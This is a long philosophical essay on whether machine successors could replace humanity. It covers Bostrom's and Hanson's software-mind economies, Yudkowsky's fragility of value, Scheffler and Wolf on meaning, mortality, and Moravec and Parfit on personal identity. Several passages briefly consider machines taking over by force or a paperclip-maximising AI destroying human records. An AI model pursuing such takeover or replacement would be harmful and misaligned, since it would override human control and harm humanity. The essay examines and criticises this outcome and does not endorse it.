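In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described how minds that run as software, such as uploads, could end up with little to spare for hobbies. Software is quick to copy, but each copy needs computing power, so the population could grow until a typical mind earned only enough to cover its own running costs. Economists call this a Malthusian economy, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to catch up with the food supply.

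Some of these minds would spend part of their time on what Bostrom calls eudaemonic activities, after the Greek word for flourishing, such as humour, love, games, art, dancing and philosophy. Others would spend all their time working and copying themselves. This second group would multiply faster and eventually make up nearly the whole population.

Bostrom argues that humans evolved to play because it helped our ancestors win mates and allies. Dancing well showed that they were healthy and making a good joke showed that they had a quick mind, and these signals were hard to fake. Software minds could prove their abilities with less effort, perhaps by letting a trusted inspector test them or read their code, so dancing would take up time without bringing them any advantage.

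Bostrom described two ways this could end. In one, minds are still conscious but spend their lives on repetitive drudgery. In the other, they buy standard modules for one mental task after another. Each purchase makes sense to the mind making it, because a specialized module does the task better, but the eventual result is a very productive system with no conscious mind left in it.

He offered these as possibilities, not predictions. In such conditions, a country that protected its poets on its own would fall behind countries that didn't, so the only remedy he could see was what he calls a singleton, a single world authority with no serious rivals. It could tax the pure workers or find another way to make flourishing competitive again.

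A mind that falls behind could still survive, however. With enough savings, it could paint all day and still pay for the computing power it runs on, even as its share of a growing economy shrank. It would be in danger only if faster-growing minds could take its property or push up the price of that computing power. This seems quite likely in a crowded world of software, but it depends on law and politics as well as on selection.

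Alexander's 2014 essay is more pessimistic than Bostrom's paper. He was pretty sure that fierce competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other must eliminate everything that isn't maximally productive, including love, family, art and hobbies. An agent that gave up some income on principle would, he argued, go extinct. He found one faint hope, in a section he labels crackpottery. The tiny, very fast agents of such an economy might act so predictably that their behaviour would amount to a new physics. Patterns could form in it, copy themselves, evolve and perhaps one day think, without knowing that their laws of nature were the workings of a market.

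### Hanson's defence of minds that work all the time

The economist Robin Hanson is more cheerful about such a world. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of "ems", uploaded human minds that work most of their waking hours and copy themselves whenever there is a job to do. In *Book Review* (2016), Alexander said he liked the book, but he expected ems to lose their leisure, then their interest in sex, and, with the help of stimulants, any thought beyond the task in front of them. He wrote that they would "no more fall in love than an automobile would eat hay and whinny", and he saw almost no difference between their world and an economy with no people in it.

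In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies partly with factual claims. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A mind that wanders from its task sometimes finds a problem or an opportunity that nobody was looking for. People who only do their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and pay attention to office politics, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships. All these habits arose because they helped our ancestors compete. Hanson therefore expects selection to repair and repurpose them, which makes more sense than discarding most of the mind and starting again.

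He also questions Alexander's sense of what is valuable. Alexander had a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and wrote long essays in his spare time. Hanson thinks an em economy would want many copies of him, and finds it odd that Alexander sees value only in his few idle hours. Hanson argues that most of the people we admire are workaholics, so we should be able to admire workaholic ems too.

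The point about admiration is a good one. A violinist who practises eight hours a day isn't missing out on art, and much of what people enjoy most is work. Hanson's factual claims fit the early years much better, when ems are still close copies of human brains, and he limits himself to that period and offers no long-term assurances. A reader commenting on his post pointed out that this period might end quickly. If a researcher edits one em so that it does the same job with 10% less computing power, its copies can take over a whole industry, so many people would look for such edits.

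Play would also be insecure in Hanson's world. An em would get walks in virtual woods because they make it more productive, and would lose them as soon as somebody found a pill that worked better. Plenty of human leisure, such as company retreats, already serves productivity in this way. But people also play when it does them no good, and Hanson gives no reason to think that such play would last.

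The economist Bryan Caplan criticised the book from the opposite direction. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), he complained that Hanson based the whole book on the assumption that ems are "just as human as you or me", and that Hanson said very little about how biological people would live in the meantime. Hanson called this a complaint about language and emphasis, but his defence depends on the assumption. Ems have friendships and wandering minds for selection to act on because they begin as people. Engineers who build an artificial mind from scratch don't have to give it these traits.

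### What happens if one value is missing

Even a machine with no rivals could make a worthless future if its goals were slightly wrong. Yudkowsky argued this in 2009 in *Value is Fragile*. He claimed that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it inherits, in reliable detail, both human morals and what he calls metamorals, the standards by which people correct their morals.

Yudkowsky supports the claim with three imaginary minds, each of which has nearly everything that humans value. One lacks only boredom, the human wish not to do the same thing again and again, so it replays a single perfect experience until the end of time. Another wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels as if it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The last makes real discoveries but has no experiences,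 so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't quite know whether this last mind is possible.

Yudkowsky argues that a mind changes its goals only if something it already cares about gives it a reason to. A mind that has never been bothered by repetition has no such reason to abandon an endless loop, so he rejects the common reply that any really intelligent mind would see that the loop is pointless.

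A better reply is that boredom is useful. An agent that never tries anything new will miss better methods, so we would expect any successful agent to have something like boredom. Yudkowsky answers with a standard problem in AI, in which a gambler faces ten slot machines with different odds. The sensible strategy is to try them all until it is fairly clear which one pays best, and then play that one forever. Curiosity of this kind would then end, but people want new songs even when they already know some excellent ones.

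Unlike the slot machines, though, the world changes, so an agent with rivals, or with a galaxy to explore, might have reasons to keep investigating for a very long time. Its life would then be varied, but not necessarily enjoyable. An agent that studies ten thousand alloys to make better paperclips, for example, is working rather than playing.

Engineers can also reward an AI for novelty directly, but this can go wrong. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained an agent to explore a maze by rewarding it for seeing things it could not predict. When they put a television in the maze and let the agent change channels, the screen kept supplying unpredictable pictures, and the agent took far longer to learn its way to the goal. Later methods reduce this problem, but the human taste for novelty involves more than a taste for surprise.

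Today's language models differ from anything Yudkowsky had in mind in 2009, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can explain boredom. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes how two copies of one model behave when nobody gives them anything to do. Their conversations nearly always turned to consciousness, then to mutual gratitude and spiritual language, and many trailed off into emojis or near silence. Nobody had asked for this, so it might be a first glimpse of machine leisure. But so many of the conversations went to the same place, which is what one would expect from minds that never get bored. A simpler explanation is that two models trained to be agreeable will keep agreeing with each other until they have nothing left to say.

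Yudkowsky's argument may imply too much, because people's values also differ. If one missing value can make the future worthless, a future designed by a hermit might be worthless to a comedian. Either people's values are similar enough to avoid this problem, or value is less fragile than he thinks. His examples are most convincing when one mind controls everything and pursues a single goal to the extreme. With many minds in charge, a mistake in one of them would spoil only part of the future. But many minds also bring back the competition that worried Bostrom, so a successionist who avoids one of these problems tends to face the other.

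### Goods that humans cannot imagine

If Faggella is right that successors could reach bliss and moral value beyond human imagination, asking only whether machines will have *our* goods is too modest. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* presents the successor he envisions as more capable and intelligent than we are. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, connects this hope with the idea in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* that insects can hardly learn, humans can learn but cannot redesign their bodies, and machines could redesign both their minds and their hardware. Shapiro no longer believes in succession but still finds the case for it compelling.

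The argument seems to be that, over the history of life, more capable minds have been able to enjoy more kinds of things, and that nothing suggests humans are at the top of the scale. On this view, machines could go much higher, so the best things in the universe probably lie beyond us and we should help to bring them about.

The middle step is hard to deny, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the upper limit of enjoyment. But the pattern in the history of life may not extend to machines, because every animal on the scale got its intelligence from natural selection, along with a body, hunger, pain and usually some company. Engineers are now producing intelligence without most of these, and the point of the Disneyland image is that enjoyment might not come with it. Faggella partly accepts this, since he wants consciousness to continue in the successor.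 His conclusion then holds only for conscious machines, and he can't use a machine's intelligence as proof that it is conscious.

Yudkowsky wants much the same future. He says that if things go right, the galaxy will be full of beings who look nothing like him and have pleasures he can't begin to share, and he would be glad of that. But he denies that it will happen by itself. In his view, the wish for a strange and wonderful universe is a human wish, and a machine that doesn't share it won't work to fulfil it. He also thinks some goods are more likely than others to appear in other minds. For an alien species that had evolved naturally, he rated the chance of something like pleasure and pain as high, of human-style boredom as medium, and of a sense of humour as low.

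Even if the higher goods are real, someone would still have to weigh them against people's lives, which is a separate question about whose wellbeing counts. Also, if humans can't imagine these goods, they can't check whether a successor has them, so a machine that was merely good at describing bliss would look just as worthy.

Alexander's conditions for accepting a successor are more modest and easier to discuss. In his good outcome, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, squabble over politics and build monuments to great robots of the past. They would still have art, though it might baffle us as much as *Ulysses* would baffle a caveman. In the bad outcome, a paperclip maker with no consciousness destroys even the records of human history to use their atoms. Alexander thinks the default outcome will fall somewhere in between, and he means his conditions to separate the tolerable cases from the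 catastrophic ones.

Alexander isn't sure that millions of copies of an AI model working together would meet his demand for separate individuals, because they might be more like a hive mind than a nation. If people make music largely to impress each other, as Bostrom's account of play implies, a hive mind would lack that reason to make it. Alexander adds that music in particular looks like a by-product of other features of the human brain, and ruthless optimisation for some goal could easily remove it.

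He also asks that the successors not take over by force, a condition unrelated to their artistic ability. He doesn't expect AIs to meet these conditions by default, and he thinks making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust with humanity's fate.

Some of his conditions are easier to test than others. People could find out whether machines study things that serve no purpose, or whether they disagree with each other about poems when nobody is watching. Consciousness is much harder to test for, particularly in systems trained on human writing, which includes thousands of descriptions of what it's like to love a piece of music. These systems could produce another such description whether or not they had ever enjoyed music.

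## Whether human lives keep their meaning if humanity is replaced

Some critics think that replacing humanity with machines would take away much of the point of the lives of people alive today, whatever the machines might come to enjoy. They think this loss would begin as soon as people expected to be replaced. Whether the critics are right depends on what makes a life meaningful.

The philosopher Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, begins with things people do neither for their own benefit nor out of duty. She stays up all night sewing her daughter a butterfly costume for Halloween. Losing sleep isn't good for her and no moral rule requires it, so she says she acts out of love. People also act out of love for philosophy, the cello or a garden. On her account, a life gets meaning when someone loves something worth loving and acts on that love, rather than only admiring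 it from a distance.

In the Greek myth, the gods make Sisyphus roll a stone up a hill forever, and it always rolls back down. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on him and injected him with a drug that made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would give Sisyphus a good life. Wolf disagrees, because the rolling achieves nothing, and she suspects that the drug has either deluded him or dulled his mind. She also imagines that the stone happens to scare away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. She thinks this wouldn't give his life meaning either if he didn't care about the community.

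Meaning in this sense differs from happiness. A hot fudge sundae gives pleasure but little fulfilment, while someone nursing a sick friend may be miserable and still have no doubt that it is worth doing. Meaning also differs from a cosmic purpose, which is a part in a plan for the whole universe. Successionists often offer people a cosmic purpose, as Faggella did when he described humanity as carrying a flame. But suppose a woman's old emails helped to train a machine that later settles the galaxy. Like Sisyphus with the vultures, she gains no meaning from her contribution unless she cares about what it achieves.

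Wolf needs some standard of what is worth loving, and this is the most disputed part of her account. She thinks a life spent on sudokus is worthless but that basketball has a value of its own, and one could reasonably ask what the difference is. But the question of replacement requires only clear cases, such as medicine, music and bringing up children, which hardly anyone doubts are worth caring about.

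### Scheffler's argument from the end of humanity

Many of these things depend on a future that the people who care about them will not see. In his lectures *The Afterlife*, which became the book *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean only that other people go on living after you die. He asks you to suppose that you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He expects that you would be appalled, although you would never experience the collision, and would lose interest in much of what you now do.

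Part of the horror is that your family and friends would die in the collision. To remove this, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years, but everyone alive can still expect a normal lifespan. Like James, Scheffler finds it plausible that apathy and despair would spread anyway.

He points out that everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, yet no world leader has called a crisis meeting about it. People keep working even though they know they will die. If they would give up much of that work on learning that nobody would come after them, then in this one respect the survival of strangers matters more to them than their own.

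Different activities would suffer for different reasons. Cancer research may take decades to succeed, and it mostly benefits future patients. Artists and scholars often have a future audience in mind. People who belong to a tradition are trying to hand it on. Scheffler also wonders whether reading a novel or eating an excellent meal would be as rewarding, since people may think of a good life as one link in a chain of generations. He allows for exceptions, such as friendship and relief from severe pain.

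One could object that people in the infertile world are worried only about who will look after them in old age. In reply, Scheffler imagines that they have "thoughtfully preprogrammed caregiver robots". He finds it incredible that they could then face the end of humanity calmly. If he is right, machines that only keep the last humans comfortable would not solve the problem.

He also imagines a drug that makes people falsely believe that humanity will continue. Most of us would not see this as a good way to make our work matter again, because we want people to actually exist after us. A government that planned to replace humanity could not protect the meaning of its citizens' lives just by keeping the plan secret.

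### Activities that need no future

Wolf replied to Scheffler that the news would be a terrible shock, but that people could and should "snap out of it". According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks they would still have reason to create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt agreed with her about art. *How the Afterlife Matters* (Oxford University Press) summarises his view that people value music, friendship and creative work partly for their own sake, so painting and writing novels would still matter.

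Wolf replies by asking how people ought to react rather than how they would. Even if everybody despaired, she says, they might be mistaken. Scheffler finds it implausible that despair about cancer research would be a mistake, but he is less certain about intellectual work. He imagines a historian who loses faith in his planned research on Bulgarian military history. The historian may be wrong, or he may have discovered that the value of his work depended more on later historians than he had realised.

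Mark Johnston, who reviewed the book in Boston Review, gives a longer list of joys that need no future, including dancing, making love, telling stories and playing games. He also argues that Scheffler's argument leads to an absurd conclusion. Suppose that a life can have value only if lives of value come after it. The last generation's lives would then have no value, so neither would their parents' lives, and so on back to the first humans. Since humanity will end one day, nobody would ever have lived a life of value. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with money from later ones and collapses when no more come.

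The argument works against anyone who thinks that all value depends on the future. Scheffler claims only that the value of many activities does. But he does not explain very well why humanity's end in eighty years should trouble us when its end in a few billion years does not. He suspects that people cannot grasp such long periods, and he admits that he isn't sure they have a reason to react differently.

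So human lives would still have meaning if humanity were replaced. Even in a world due to end, Wolf would have a reason to sew the costume if she had a daughter to sew it for. Replacement would mainly undermine the meaning of work aimed at the future, including much of science, politics, building and teaching.

The effect on the meaning of people's lives would also depend on when they expected the replacement to happen. Scheffler thinks their peace of mind requires only that humanity last for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after their own deaths. A cancer researcher today would be troubled by a replacement she expected within her children's lifetimes, but hardly by one that nobody expected for ten thousand years.

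### Whether machine successors could take the place of descendants

Successionists can answer that somebody would still come after us and carry on our work. Scheffler considers a similar case in a footnote, where humans are about to disappear and a new species of nonhuman persons is about to appear on Earth. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what the newcomers were like and how their history related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem as good as the survival of humanity.

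Scheffler's main reason is that people want to feel at home in the future. Someone who dies leaving friends, or a community that will carry on, can think of the future as a party they had to leave early. Without those people, the future is more like a gathering of strangers. Scheffler doubts that a new species would make people feel at home. Machines that people had built and taught would be more likely to do so than creatures with no connection to humanity, although much would depend on how the machines treated the memory of their makers.

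John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, accepts Scheffler's claim that our lives get some of their meaning from those who come after us. He argues that machines could fill that role as well as human descendants, and perhaps better. In the infertile world, people despair over the absence of strangers, so he concludes that the next generation need not be genetically linked to us. He thinks it should reason roughly as we do and care about similar things, and suitably designed machines could meet this condition. They would also have a better chance of keeping our projects going, because they would be hardier than humans and need no air or water on long space voyages.

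To test this, Danaher repeats the asteroid case with a next generation made up entirely of machines like Data, the humanlike android in *Star Trek*. He thinks you would feel similar despair if you learned that a disaster would wipe them out thirty days after your death, and that this shows we could be equally invested in them.

The test doesn't quite show this. People would also be very upset to learn that all whales were about to die, even though whales can't take the place of grandchildren. A better test would start with the despair of the infertile world and ask whether the androids' arrival would lift it. It might lift some of it, since childless people often find great satisfaction in pupils or apprentices, and an android apprentice who cared about the work could be a real comfort. But most childless people now live among other people's children, and in the infertile world there would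 be none.

Danaher's proposal is also much milder than the ones that worry critics. He doesn't want people to stop having children. He wants the machines' abilities to be within the normal human range or slightly beyond it, because drastically different machines might no longer care about our projects. Faggella's successor and Moravec's superminds are supposed to be far beyond us. Danaher's argument doesn't support successors like these, and his reason for keeping the machines close to us counts against them.

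The successors would presumably also need to be conscious. The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça have proposed AI successors as insurance in case a disaster kills everyone. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their proposal, asks how many of us would want to live extra years as sleepwalkers. You could finish your novel in that state, but nobody, including you, would ever consciously read it. A civilisation of unconscious machines completing humanity's projects would be in much the same position.

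Danaher answers that we can never be certain that other humans are conscious, so we should judge machines as we judge each other, by how they behave. But we have more evidence about other humans, who have brains like ours and came into the world in the same way. If machines replaced humanity and we were wrong about all of them, no conscious beings would be left, which is a greater loss than one person's mistaken friendship with an android.

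### A researcher, a composer and a believer

Suppose a cancer researcher is working on a treatment that will take sixty years to perfect. If machines finish it after the last humans have died, there will be no human patients to treat. Extinction would also end human deaths from cancer, but that would not console her, because she wanted people to live. While there are still humans, machines could help her a great deal by finding the cure in five years instead of sixty. Her discoveries about how cells work might also interest them later. But nobody can continue her main project, curing people, once there are no people left.

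A composer has less to lose, because composers have long had reason to hope for listeners they will never meet. Franz Schubert's last symphony had its first public performance in 1839, 11 years after his death. Conscious machines that could hear might be such listeners, though Leithauser would have doubted whether minds that never die could understand a requiem. If no such machines existed, the composer could still rely on Frankfurt's point that writing music is worth doing for its own sake, but some composers would find it hard to keep writing without the hope of an audience.

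Whether machines could carry on a religious tradition depends on the religion. At the Passover meal, Jewish parents tell their children how their ancestors came out of Egypt, and many other Jewish practices concern food, rest, marriage and burial. A machine could recite the words, but it would not eat the meal or descend from those ancestors. Zen Buddhism passes from teacher to pupil regardless of descent, and since 2019 the Kodaiji temple in Kyoto has had a robot called Mindar that preaches on the Heart Sutra. Buddhists would still have to decide whether a machine could be an heir to the teaching or only a recording of it, and engineers could not settle that for them by building a more convincing robot.

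Some religious believers might find the end of humanity easier to face than an atheist would. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes Scheffler and his critics for taking their examples from recent films and novels and leaving out centuries of religious thought about living well in a world that may end at any time. Scheffler does discuss people who expect to survive their own deaths. He thinks this belief might protect the meaning of their lives, but he worries that it could make them too ready to accept the disappearance of life on Earth.

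A planned replacement might be harder to bear than extinction by an asteroid. In *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, published in The New Atlantis, the political theorist Charles T. Rubin reviews a book by the critic Adam Kirsch about thinkers who welcome human extinction. Rubin asks why anyone would maintain institutions if AI is going to solve every problem and then take over, or have children if humanity neither has a future nor deserves one. He grants that extinction may come one day, but he thinks that making it a goal would undermine the work people have to do in the meantime. A successionist could reply that preparing worthy successors is a great project. That project may well give meaning to the lives of people who believe in it, but everyone else would experience only the loss.

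### Whether a meaningful life needs an end

Visions of uploading raise almost the opposite worry, that people would live too long. Bernard Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its name from a play by Karel Čapek. In the play, an elixir has kept Elina Makropulos at the age of 42 for three hundred years. Everything now bores her, and she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams argued that her boredom was no accident. What he called categorical desires, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up, give people a reason to go on living. Hunger is different, since it gives you a reason to eat only if you are going to be alive anyway. An endless life would be worth wanting only if you remained yourself and the life suited the aims you have now. If your character stayed the same, you would eventually have done everything that could mean anything to a person like you.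 If it kept changing, your present aims would disappear, and it is hard to see why you should look forward to a life organised around someone else's aims.

Scheffler thinks that, if Williams is right, mortals as much as immortals want to go on living so that they can lose themselves in other things. In a lecture on death printed in the same book, he agrees with Williams that immortality would not be desirable. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that love, achievement, humour and the other things we cherish have value for us because of their place in lives with a beginning, a middle and an end. He therefore concludes that people need to die themselves and also need others to live on after them, which he finds "strange and unsettling".

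The philosopher John Martin Fischer answered Williams in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). Some pleasures are exhausted after one or two tries, but people can enjoy others, such as music, good food and friendship, again and again if they leave some time in between. Elina Makropulos is also an odd example to generalise from, because she keeps changing her name to hide her secret and has outlived nearly everyone she cared about. She may be more lonely than bored. Williams's argument has little force against a life of 170 years, or against a very long life that a person can choose to end. But it is a problem for Moravec, whose immortal minds keep adapting from the inside and so may lose the aims that gave them a reason to continue.

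Leon Kass, a physician who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, defended mortality in "L'Chaim and Its Limits" (2001). He argued that people take life seriously because their time is short. He also connected mortality with the love of beautiful things that fade, and with courage and sacrifice, since someone who cannot die cannot risk death for anyone. He found the lives of Homer's immortal gods shallow and frivolous compared with those of the heroes. He doubted that a longer life would add much enjoyment, and asked whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games.

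Quite a few of the goods that Kass says depend on mortality would probably survive without it. Life expectancy has more than doubled since 1800, with little sign that people have become less serious or less brave as a result. Small children throw themselves into things without thinking about death. Kass's point about courage is stronger, because an invulnerable being couldn't risk its life as a firefighter does. But we don't keep buildings flammable so that firefighters can be brave, and people who need rescuing would gladly have avoided the danger.

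Danaher faces a version of this objection because he recommends machines partly for being less fragile than we are. If human values come from living with danger, sturdier successors might not share them. He replies that the machines could still suffer accidents, violent attacks or a loss of power. This seems right, so even the most durable successor would have reason to be careful.

Kass thought that the proper answer to death was to have children and pass on one's hopes and traditions to them, and that people who tried to live for ever would leave less room for the young. He does not side with people who want humanity to make way for machines, and Rubin uses the same idea to explain why the death of a species differs from the death of a person. One person's death can contribute to a meaningful life because that person belongs to a succession of generations, which extinction would end.

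### Having nothing left to do

People might also survive, healthy and with plenty of children, beside machines that do everything better. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* asks what would be left for humanity if AI replaced people in everything from industry to philosophy. Bostrom wrote a book about the question, *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumes that the technology works and that people have dealt with the dangers and share the wealth, then asks whether life would still have a point.

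Bostrom is less concerned about the loss of paid work than about what he calls deep redundancy, in which leisure loses its purpose too. Rich people without jobs have always found ways to fill their time. But you would have no need to exercise if a pill kept you fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge into your brain, and a robot might even be better at looking after your children. He suggests five sources of value that might remain.

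The simplest of these is pleasure. Bostrom thinks we should not dismiss it too quickly. Advanced technology could let people feel wonderful nearly all the time and never be bored, which would answer Elina Makropulos's complaint. But on Wolf's account, a person who has only pleasure is like Sisyphus after the injection, content but without a meaningful life.

Bostrom therefore adds that people could enjoy experiences worth having, such as understanding deep truths or taking in great beauty. They would then love something worthy of love, which satisfies half of Wolf's account. But they would still be passive, and Wolf thinks a meaningful life requires doing something.

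People could also do things for their own sake, such as gardening, dancing or talking all night, and it wouldn't matter that a robot gardens better. This doesn't seem to me to involve any trick, and it should satisfy Johnston and Frankfurt, who already thought that much of the value in human lives comes from such activities.

People sometimes also need a goal to strive for, and Bostrom suggests they could set themselves artificial ones. Golfers, for example, accept a rule against carrying the ball to the hole because they want the challenge. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people in a utopia would spend their time on games. Scheffler gives a reason to doubt that games could fill a whole life. He thinks people enjoy games partly as a relief from things that really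 matter, so games might lose their appeal if little else mattered. But he isn't sure, and says people might instead cling to games as a substitute.

Bostrom's last source of value is people's relationships and customs, which give them some goals that only a particular person can fulfil. A machine could make a better butterfly costume than Wolf's overnight, with the wings at a perfect angle, but her daughter might want one that her mother had sewn. Keeping a promise and honouring one's ancestors also require a particular person. This is probably his best answer to critics who fear that nobody would need them, but it works only while people go on wanting things from each other. Wolf would lose her reason to sew if her daughter came to prefer the machine's costumes and company, as *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests people might.

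None of the five replaces having a say in important decisions. People may want to govern themselves even if they do it badly, and a parliament that debated for fun while machines ran the country would not satisfy them. Bostrom's answer also requires living people, so it does not address the objection to human extinction.

The researcher, the composer and the believer would fare differently in his utopia. The researcher would lose her work, but she should be delighted if a machine cured cancer. If she weren't, she may have cared more about the research than about the patients. The composer could keep composing, but might mind that nobody needed new music from a human. The believer would lose the least, because a machine could not say her prayers for her, even if it prayed more beautifully than she did.

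## What would make a machine successor one of us

A machine can't say a believer's prayers for her, but if she could become the machine, she might go on saying them herself. Whether she could become it depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Successionists who call machines our heirs, or the next stage of humanity, rely on similar claims about what makes a species or a tradition the same over time, and they often shift from one claim to another.

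A person normally lasts because one body carries one mind from birth to death. A species outlasts its members because they have offspring. Many biologists define membership in a species by descent, so an exact copy of a tiger assembled from atoms on another planet would not strictly be a tiger. A tradition such as violin making continues because newcomers learn it from people who already make violins, whether or not they are related.

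Culture, personal identity and the human species need not survive together. A machine that learned from the last violin maker would carry on her craft without being her or being human. If she moved her mind into a computer and everyone else died, she might survive although her species had not. Leithauser noticed this in Moravec's *Mind Children* and recalled the poet Swinburne's line that men are mortal but man is not. Moravec imagined the reverse, in which individuals would never die but the species would vanish.

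### Moravec's pattern identity

*Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) describes an early version of the robot surgeon's operation. The surgeon examines a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that behaves the same way, and connects the program to the rest of the brain through tiny relays. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and repeats the process with the next clump until the whole mind runs on a computer.

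The layer-by-layer version that horrified Penrose came later. In *After Life*, it ends with the surgeon's hand resting deep in the brainstem. When the surgeon withdraws it, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. The patient experiences a moment of quiet and darkness, then opens a new pair of eyes.

Replacing the brain gradually makes each step look harmless. Losing 100 neurons wouldn't kill you if something else took over their function, and losing the last clump seems no different from losing the first. If you survive the whole operation, your survival can't depend on the original brain tissue. Moravec concluded that a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body". He called this view pattern identity and contrasted it with body identity, the view that a person lasts only as long as the physical body does.

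Steps that are harmless on their own can do harm together, just as losing one hair never makes a man bald but losing all of them does. Penrose's fear that awareness might fade during the operation without anyone noticing is a version of this problem. Moravec can reply that our bodies replace most of their atoms over the years anyway, and we don't consider that death.

He also offered gentler routes, one of which doesn't fit his own definition. You would wear a small computer for most of your life, and it would learn to imitate you well enough to fool your friends on the phone. When you died, it would move into a robot body and take over your responsibilities. But a program can predict what you would say by a process quite unlike the one in your head, so fooling your friends wouldn't be enough to make it you, just as a good impressionist doesn't become the person he imitates.

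### Two copies made at once

Suppose a machine scans a woman called Anna, destroys her body and sends the information to a receiver on Mars and another on Venus. Each receiver builds an exact copy of her. Moravec thought that both would be Anna. He compared her to a message that appears in thousands of books and is still one message.

The two copies of Anna would not remain one person for long, because each would start having her own experiences. Moravec accepted this. He thought that if someone killed one copy at the moment of arrival, Anna would still exist in the other, but that killing one after a year would be the murder of a unique human being. He admitted he couldn't say exactly when one person became two.

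After a year, the women on Mars and Venus are two different people, so they can't both be Anna, and neither has a better claim to be her. Yet if the receiver on Venus had broken down, the woman on Mars would presumably be Anna. Oddly, whether Anna is alive on Mars would then depend on whether the receiver on Venus worked.

The problem is worse if the scanner leaves the original unharmed. Moravec joked that the customer should "please dispose of properly" the old body, but Anna would still be alive in it. He thought that someone with a recent backup would fear death out of an instinct left over from when people had only one copy, since everything she might have done or thought would still be possible. That means the world would lose little, but it gives Anna no reason to be calm about being killed.

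Pattern identity also guarantees less than it first seems to. Moravec expected uploaded people to swap memories and skills until each of them remembered mostly other people's experiences and the concept of "you" became fuzzy. In *Uploading*, a hostile essay, the primitivist writer Filiss dismisses pattern identity by quoting Moravec's later admission that a mind without a body "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

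### Parfit on what matters in survival

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought both sides were worrying about the wrong thing. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, he asks you to imagine operations that replace 1% of your cells with exact duplicates, then 2%, and so on, up to 100%. You would clearly survive the smallest operation. After the largest, many people would say that you had died and a replica had taken your place. So there should be a point, perhaps at 49%, where replacing a few more cells makes the difference between life and death. Parfit found this very hard to believe. Nobody could find that point, because whoever woke up would feel sure of being you.

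Parfit explained this by arguing that people have no soul or separate self beyond their bodies and experiences. Once you know how many cells the surgeons will replace and what the patient will remember, you know everything that will happen. Whether to call the patient "you" is then a choice of words. He compared this to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name and rules. Someone who insisted that it must really be either the old club or a new one would misunderstand what a club is.

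He then asked whether identity is what we should care about. Uzquiano, in *What Matters in Survival*, sets out the argument as a small equation:

PI = R + U

Here PI is personal identity, R is psychological continuity (links such as memory, character and intentions), and U is uniqueness, meaning that only one future person has those links to you. When Anna's only copy is on Mars, she has both R and U. Switching on the receiver on Venus creates a second copy, which removes U but doesn't change her relation to the woman on Mars. If that relation was worth having before, it should be worth nearly as much now. A double could cause practical problems, such as a dispute over Anna's flat, but it would be nothing like death.

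Parfit reached the same conclusion by imagining an operation in which surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body. He thought that he would be neither of the resulting people, but that this would be about as good as surviving. He also wrote that "ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and having a Replica", which makes his view less cheerful than it sounds.

Mark Johnston objected that identity could matter in itself, even if it consists of smaller facts that don't. Otherwise nothing would matter, since everything may consist of facts about particles. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit replied that he meant a much closer relation between facts. Knowing where all the particles are doesn't tell you who is in love, but if you know all about someone's body and mind, the only question left is about words. This seems right about the 49% case. But people also care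 about history. A widow would refuse to exchange her husband's ring for a perfect duplicate, and which ring he wore is a fact about the world, not a question about words.

Parfit thought that nations were like clubs, and the same seems true of humanity. If we knew everything that had happened to people and machines, it would often be an empty question whether the machines were "still humanity". So successionists can't make extinction harmless by calling the machines our descendants, and critics can't show that anything has been lost merely by refusing to call them human.

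Other questions are not empty, such as whether people died, whether anybody remembers their lives, and whether the machines learned anything from them. Parfit insisted that whether something is conscious is also a question of this kind. When an injured insect wriggles, there is a real difference between its being in pain and its feeling nothing.

His argument may comfort Anna, because somebody on Mars will have her memories and finish her book. It offers no such comfort to her neighbour. He never entered the scanner, so no machine will be psychologically continuous with him, even one that has read everything he ever posted online.

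### Machines as children

Moravec and Sutton therefore need a different argument for machines that engineers build from scratch, and both compare these machines to children. Parents pass on genes, a language, habits and sometimes property. Adoption shows that a child need not share its parents' genes. A language model has also been trained on more human words than any child will take in.

But adoptive parents spend years looking after one particular child, whereas companies train a model on the writing of strangers and then sell its work. If models were children, it would be wrong for companies to own them, hire out copies of them or delete old versions. Some people who worry about the welfare of AI systems draw that conclusion. Anyone who uses the comparison only to argue that machines should inherit the Earth ignores the duties parents have to their children.

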